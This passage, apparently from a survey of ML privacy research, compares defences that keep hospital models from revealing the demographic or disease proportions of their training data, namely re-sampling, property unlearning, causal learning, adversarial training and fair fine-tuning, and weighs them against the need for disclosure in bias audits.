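Suppose 2,000 of a hospital's 10,000 records belong to women, and the hospital wants to hide this 20%. It could use *under-sampling*, the same defence as subsampling for chatbots, and drop men's records at random until 2,000 remain, leaving 4,000 records for training. Raising a share from *w* to a target *t* this way keeps a fraction *w*/*t* of the records. If 2% of the patients had HIV, a target of 50% would keep only 400 records, while a target of 5% would keep 4,000. As with the chatbots, the target should come from a public source. The hospital could instead use *over-sampling*, keeping every man's record and repeating the women's until there are 8,000, so that each woman's record appears four times.

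Suri and colleagues tested both methods against their KL-divergence attack, with an even split as the target. The table shows the attack's average accuracy at distinguishing a 50% share from ten others. In the last column, the attacker also under-samples the data for the shadow models.

| Data and targeted share | No defence | Over-sampling | Under-sampling | Under-sampling, attacker copies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
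| Census, women | 82.5% | 51.9% | 56.7% | 80.4% |
| Hand X-rays, younger children | 99.8% | 60.2% | 59.1% | 50.0% |
| Celebrity photographs, women | 85.3% | 53.8% | 53.7% | 64.7% |

Re-sampling worked far better than noise against an attacker who did not adapt, and the models lost at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. The X-ray models still leaked some information, as the attack could tell a proportion of 50% from one of 20% more than 70% of the time.

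On the census data, however, an attacker who copied the defence regained almost everything the defence had taken away. Suri and colleagues give this result in an appendix, while their main text concludes that re-sampling can "virtually eliminate inference risk". A likely reason is the size of the training set. A hospital whose 10,000 records were already balanced would train on all of them instead of 4,000, and a model trained on more data behaves differently. Suri and colleagues did not test an attacker who copies over-sampling.

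A hospital could close this gap by deciding in advance to train on 2,000 women and 2,000 men, whatever the share of women in its records. If the distribution of women's records doesn't depend on that share, and neither does the distribution of men's, the training set has the same distribution whatever the share is, so no attack on the model could recover it. Nobody has reported a test of this method, and a hospital with 10,000 records, half from women and half from men, would have to leave out 60% of them.

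An attacker who already knows some of the original records could also estimate the original proportion by using membership inference to test which of those records are still in the data. In the example, all the women stay in the data but only a quarter of the men do. If the attack finds all 100 women the attacker knows about but only 25 of 100 men, the original share of women was 25 / (25 + 100) = 20%. Real membership inference is much less reliable. In the tests with 100 known records per group, the estimates were less useful to the attacker than one leaked record on all three datasets.

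Re-sampling also has drawbacks that average accuracy does not show. Balancing the census data by sex changed the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) by one or two percent for some racial groups. For the X-rays, precision changed by as much as 20%, rising for some groups and falling for others.

Re-sampling can also make the predictions wrong for the hospital's own patients. In the toy example with one symptom, a model trained on 20% women predicts a 26% risk of illness, which is correct for that hospital. A model trained on data re-sampled to balance the sexes predicts 20%. It hides the ratio because its predictions no longer reflect the hospital's patients. The hospital could keep the original model for its own doctors and release only the one trained on re-sampled data.

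### Property unlearning

Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned*, tried to remove a property from a model after training. The hospital builds an attack on its own model by training shadow models on data with each of two candidate ratios, then training a meta-classifier that reads their weights. Suppose the meta-classifier assigns probabilities of 92% and 8% to the two ratios. The hospital calculates how each weight in its model affects this output, then adjusts the weights slightly to bring both probabilities closer to 50%. If a step does not help, the hospital undoes it and tries one half as large.

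Unlearning usually took 2 to 20 rounds and less than half a minute, not counting the time to train the shadow models. In a test on census data, the meta-classifier could initially tell models trained on 50% women from those trained on 33% women with 99.3% accuracy. After unlearning, its output was close to 50% for both kinds. The models lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on average, and no more than 0.8 points in similar tests on images.

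A real attacker would use a different meta-classifier, so Stock and colleagues trained 20 of them to detect whether models had learned from noisy images of handwritten digits. They ran the defence on each of 200 models with 15 meta-classifiers in turn, then tested the result with the other five. After one round, these five were still right about most models. After about ten rounds, their average output was near 50%, the defence's goal, but even after 15 rounds some were right about most or all of the models with high confidence, while others were wrong with high confidence. An attacker who knew that a meta-classifier was reliably wrong could reverse its answers.

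The property seems to be spread too widely through the weights for this kind of repair. Two meta-classifiers trained on the same shadow models relied on quite different weights of the same target model. Stock and colleagues also used t-SNE, a visualisation method that places similar models near each other without any information about the property. A simple rule based on distance from the centre of the plot identified the property for 87% of the digit models and 72% of the face models, but the census models did not separate.

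All these attackers read the model's weights. Stock and colleagues regard that as the stronger threat, but the KL attack often does better with queries alone. Their procedure, property unlearning, changes the weights until one meta-classifier can no longer infer the proportion from them, but it does not require the model's answers to change. The tiny loss of accuracy suggests that most answers stay the same, so a query-based attack, which they did not test, might work as well as before. Suri and colleagues did not test property unlearning, but they criticise it for needing so many shadow models and for failing against other kinds of meta-classifier. They also say that it greatly reduces accuracy, but Stock and colleagues' figures do not support this.

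Stock and colleagues had more success changing the data before training, at least against an attacker who did not adapt. On census data, the attack's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 63.5% when they deleted the sex column, and to 61.5% when they trained on artificial records modelled on the real ones. The models' own performance fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. But the attacker had trained the shadow models on unaltered data. Zhang and colleagues deleted the same kind of column in their tests of pooled data, and the accuracy of an attacker who knew about the deletion fell by only two points. Stock and colleagues also expect an attacker who adapts to do better.

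Suri and colleagues found that stopping training early does not hide a proportion, because models often leaked a lot after a single pass through the data, before they were any good at their task. Training for far too long did reduce the leak, but it also makes a model fit its particular training records too closely, which helps membership inference.

### Training a model to rely on causes

Hartmann and colleagues proposed a defence against leakage from what a model has correctly learned. A model might, for example, predict lung disease from whether a patient smokes and whether a doctor has prescribed an inhaler. Smoking is a cause of the disease, and the prescription is a consequence. Hospitals may differ in how readily their doctors prescribe inhalers, so a model that relies on prescriptions reveals something about where its data came from. The effect of smoking on the lungs, however, should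 be much the same everywhere.

The hospital may not need to know which inputs are causes. *Invariant risk minimisation* is meant to find them by comparing data from several sources, such as hospitals. It divides the model into an encoder Φ, which summarises a patient's record *X*, and a predictor, which turns the summary into a risk. Training searches for an encoder with which the same predictor is best for every source. If inhalers are a better sign of disease at one hospital than at another, the encoder should learn to ignore inhalers.

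The method removes this source of leakage from the model's answers if

E[*Y* | Φ(*X*)]

is the same in every source, where *Y* is the label. In other words, patients with the same summary must have the same average risk wherever they come from. This need not hide what the weights reveal, and it does not remove leakage from a false assumption in the model or from having too few records.

It also would not hide the share of women in the toy example, because sex affects the risk of illness but is not one of the model's inputs. The assumption fails whenever the secret is how common some cause of the outcome is and the inputs leave that cause out.

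The experiment used artificial data from four parties with 512 records each, and the attacker tried to infer whether the fourth party had taken part. The inputs were one cause and one consequence of the label, and the link between the label and the consequence was weakest for the fourth party. An ordinary model leaked the most. When the attacker read the weights, invariant risk minimisation protected almost as well as giving the model only the cause, but it did somewhat less well than that when the attacker sent queries.

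Neither model stopped the leak completely, because the fourth party's records also made the training set larger and the learned relation more precise. The protection also made predictions worse for new data from the same parties, where the ordinary model did best. The ordinary model did worst when the researchers reversed the link between the label and its consequence. The test did not involve estimating a proportion.

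Suri and colleagues suspect that adversarial training made their photograph models leak more because it removed accidental patterns and made the models rely more on real links between sex and the task. They mention causal learning as a possible remedy, but it might also increase leakage when the secret is closely tied to the illness.

### Hiding patients' attributes in a COVID-19 model

In *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training*, Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues (2022) tried to stop a hospital model from revealing patients' age, sex and ethnicity. They trained the model on records from Oxford University Hospitals to screen patients for COVID-19 using blood tests and vital signs taken on arrival. The model does not receive the three attributes as inputs, but the tests contain information about them. For instance, men and women have different normal ranges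 for some blood tests.

The first version adds three opponents, small networks that try to predict the attributes from the model's hidden layer. This layer is the list of numbers that the model computes from a patient's record before it gives an answer. The main model is trained to minimise

*L* = *L*(COVID-19) − λ [*L*(age) + *L*(sex) + *L*(ethnicity)],

where each *L* on the right is a prediction error and λ sets the importance of privacy. The minus sign rewards the model when the opponents do badly, while the opponents keep learning to do better. The second version has no opponents and does not target particular attributes. It trains the model on slightly altered hidden layers, chosen to increase its error, much like the adversarial training that Suri and colleagues tried on photographs.

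The table shows how well an attacker could predict each attribute, measured as AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Attribute | From the tests themselves | From the unprotected model | With opponents | With altered hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, divided at 64 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Sex | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity, white or not | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

In Oxford, both protections slightly lowered the AUC for detecting COVID-19, from 0.862 to 0.855 with opponents and 0.857 with altered hidden layers. On patients from three other hospital trusts, the AUC fell by about 0.01 at most with opponents, but with altered hidden layers it fell by 0.05 in Bedford and 0.04 in Portsmouth. These larger drops are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the training did not affect how well the models generalise.

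The attack that Rohanian and colleagues describe predicts the attributes of one patient at a time, so it is attribute inference, although they call it property inference. Hiding individual attributes does not necessarily hide a proportion. The toy model's only input is a symptom that is equally common in women and men, which gives no information about any patient's sex, yet the model's prediction reveals the exact share of women in the training data.

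The evidence is limited even for individuals. The attacker learned to read the hidden layer of the unprotected model and then applied the same method to the protected ones. The numbers in a hidden layer have no fixed meaning, so this attacker might have failed just as badly on a second unprotected model that started training from different random weights. The study reports neither that comparison nor results for an attacker retrained on the protected models. The opponents provide better evidence because they adapted during training and still ended up below 50% accuracy, but a new network trained after the model was finished might do better.

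### Fair fine-tuning

Naidu proposes making a model treat groups alike so that its behaviour no longer reveals their shares of the training data. The fairness standard is *equalized odds*, which requires the model to make each kind of error at the same rate for every group. Suppose a sepsis model raises an alarm for 80% of the women who develop sepsis and 60% of the men who do. Among patients who don't develop it, the model raises a false alarm for 10% of women and 15% of men. The gaps between women and men are 20 and 5 percentage points, and the fairness gap Δ is the larger of the two.

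The owner first trains the model on its own data, then fine-tunes it on data with the other candidate mix. During fine-tuning, the owner adds λΔ to the usual measure of error to penalize unfairness. The fine-tuning data also include some of the original records, because fine-tuning without them would erase what the model learned about the first group.

#### What the proof covers

Naidu's theorem limits the attacker's advantage to Δ × *W*, where *W* reflects how much the group's share changes between the candidate datasets. The proof begins with people who have the same true label. If *s* is the share of women among the patients with sepsis, the alarm rate for these patients is

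0.8*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*) = 0.6 + 0.2*s*.

When *s* changes from 50% to 20%, the alarm rate falls from 70% to 64%. This 6-point drop is the gap (0.2) times the change in share (0.3). The proof repeats this calculation for patients without sepsis and averages the results. If the model treated women and men alike, the alarm rate would not depend on *s*.

As Naidu acknowledges, this limits only the difference in the average rate of positive predictions, so it does not cover the KL attack.

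Even for the average rate, the proof assumes that the condition is equally common in both datasets. Suppose a perfectly fair model raises an alarm for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. If 30% of intensive care patients and 10% of emergency patients develop sepsis, the overall alarm rates are 31% and 17%, although Δ is zero.

A more basic problem is that the proof runs one finished model on two populations, but the attacker has to distinguish two models trained on different data. A model that raises an alarm for everyone and a model that never does are both perfectly fair by this standard, yet an attacker can tell them apart with a single query. In the toy example, a hospital that raised an alarm at any risk above 17% would do so for every patient with the symptom if the training data were 50% women, and for none of them if the data were 80% women.

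#### What the tests measured

The experiments started with models trained on only one group. Naidu measured the gap between a model's accuracy on that group and on the other one, which is the signal used in the loss test. On census income data, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 14.3 to 2.5 percentage points, and the gap between white and non-white people fell from 15.3 to 3.7. Accuracy on the original group dropped by about four points in the sex experiment and almost nine in the race experiment. On a criminal justice dataset, the gap started at only 2.0 points and rose to 3.4. None of the tests used sepsis or other medical data.

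Most of the improvement seems to come from adding the missing group. Without any fairness penalty, fine-tuning on women and some of the original men reduced the first difference to 4.2 points. A penalty five times the usual strength increased it to 10.8 points. The fairness gap was only 1.3 in that case, so the measured difference exceeded the supposed limit.

The attack was also too weak to test the defence properly. When the original training data included at least 10% women, the difference was at most 1.6 points before any defence. Naidu did not test the defence against the KL attack, which could tell 50% from 20% women in other census data about 90% of the time. Naidu also trained the models in only one order, such as on men first and women second, so the experiments cannot show whether an attacker could distinguish the result from a model trained on women first.

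### Choosing which properties to hide

A hospital can re-sample its data, unlearn a property or apply a fairness penalty only for properties it has thought of. Causal learning and the COVID-19 model without opponents do not require the hospital to list properties in advance, but the tests did not show that either one hides a proportion. Naidu extends the theorem to several attributes at once, which does not help if the attacker picks an attribute that the hospital left out.

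Protecting several properties by re-sampling can mean discarding most of the data. Suppose a hospital has records for 10,000 patients, of whom 20% are women and 10% have HIV, and HIV is equally common in women and men. Only 200 of the patients are then women with HIV. If the hospital wants equal numbers of women with HIV, women without it, men with it and men without it, it can keep only 200 records from each group, or 800 in total.

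Related attributes can also reveal the hidden proportion. If most of the women came to the hospital to give birth, balancing the sexes would still leave many pregnant women in the dataset, and an attacker might guess that the hospital has a large maternity unit. *QuanText* tries to address this by changing related attributes too, but someone still has to list them.

### The conflict with disclosure

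Doctors considering another hospital's model have good reason to ask who was in the training data, because a model that learned from few women may work badly for women. If the hospital hides the share of women, doctors can't see this risk. Publishing the model's accuracy for each group would be a more direct check for bias, but it would also provide the kind of information that the loss and threshold tests use to infer the share.

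Some defences mislead auditors more than others. After under-sampling, the hospital can truthfully say that its model learned from 2,000 women and 2,000 men. This is more useful to a doctor than the hospital's overall patient mix, which can stay confidential. After over-sampling, a claim that half the 16,000 training records belong to women would be true but misleading, because those 8,000 records come from only 2,000 women. Property unlearning could mislead an auditor who uses a meta-classifier to check the training data, without improving the model for under-represented patients.

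Fair fine-tuning might improve the model for the neglected group, but Naidu warns that it could also enable "fairness-washing". An organisation could apply just enough of the penalty to pass a test while its model continued to discriminate in ways that nobody had measured.

A hospital can avoid part of the conflict by publishing some properties of its training data and hiding others. The age, sex and ethnic mix is often important for detecting bias, and it is rarely embarrassing for a large general hospital. Domingo-Ferrer argues that such general facts pose little risk to individuals, which supports publishing them. Revealing the share of patients with HIV or an addiction is more likely to cause harm, and that information may be less useful to doctors elsewhere.

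A property is difficult to handle when it is both sensitive and important for detecting bias, as ethnicity is at a clinic that serves one small community. The clinic could give the exact figures to a regulator in confidence and tell the public only whether each group had enough patients to test the model reliably.
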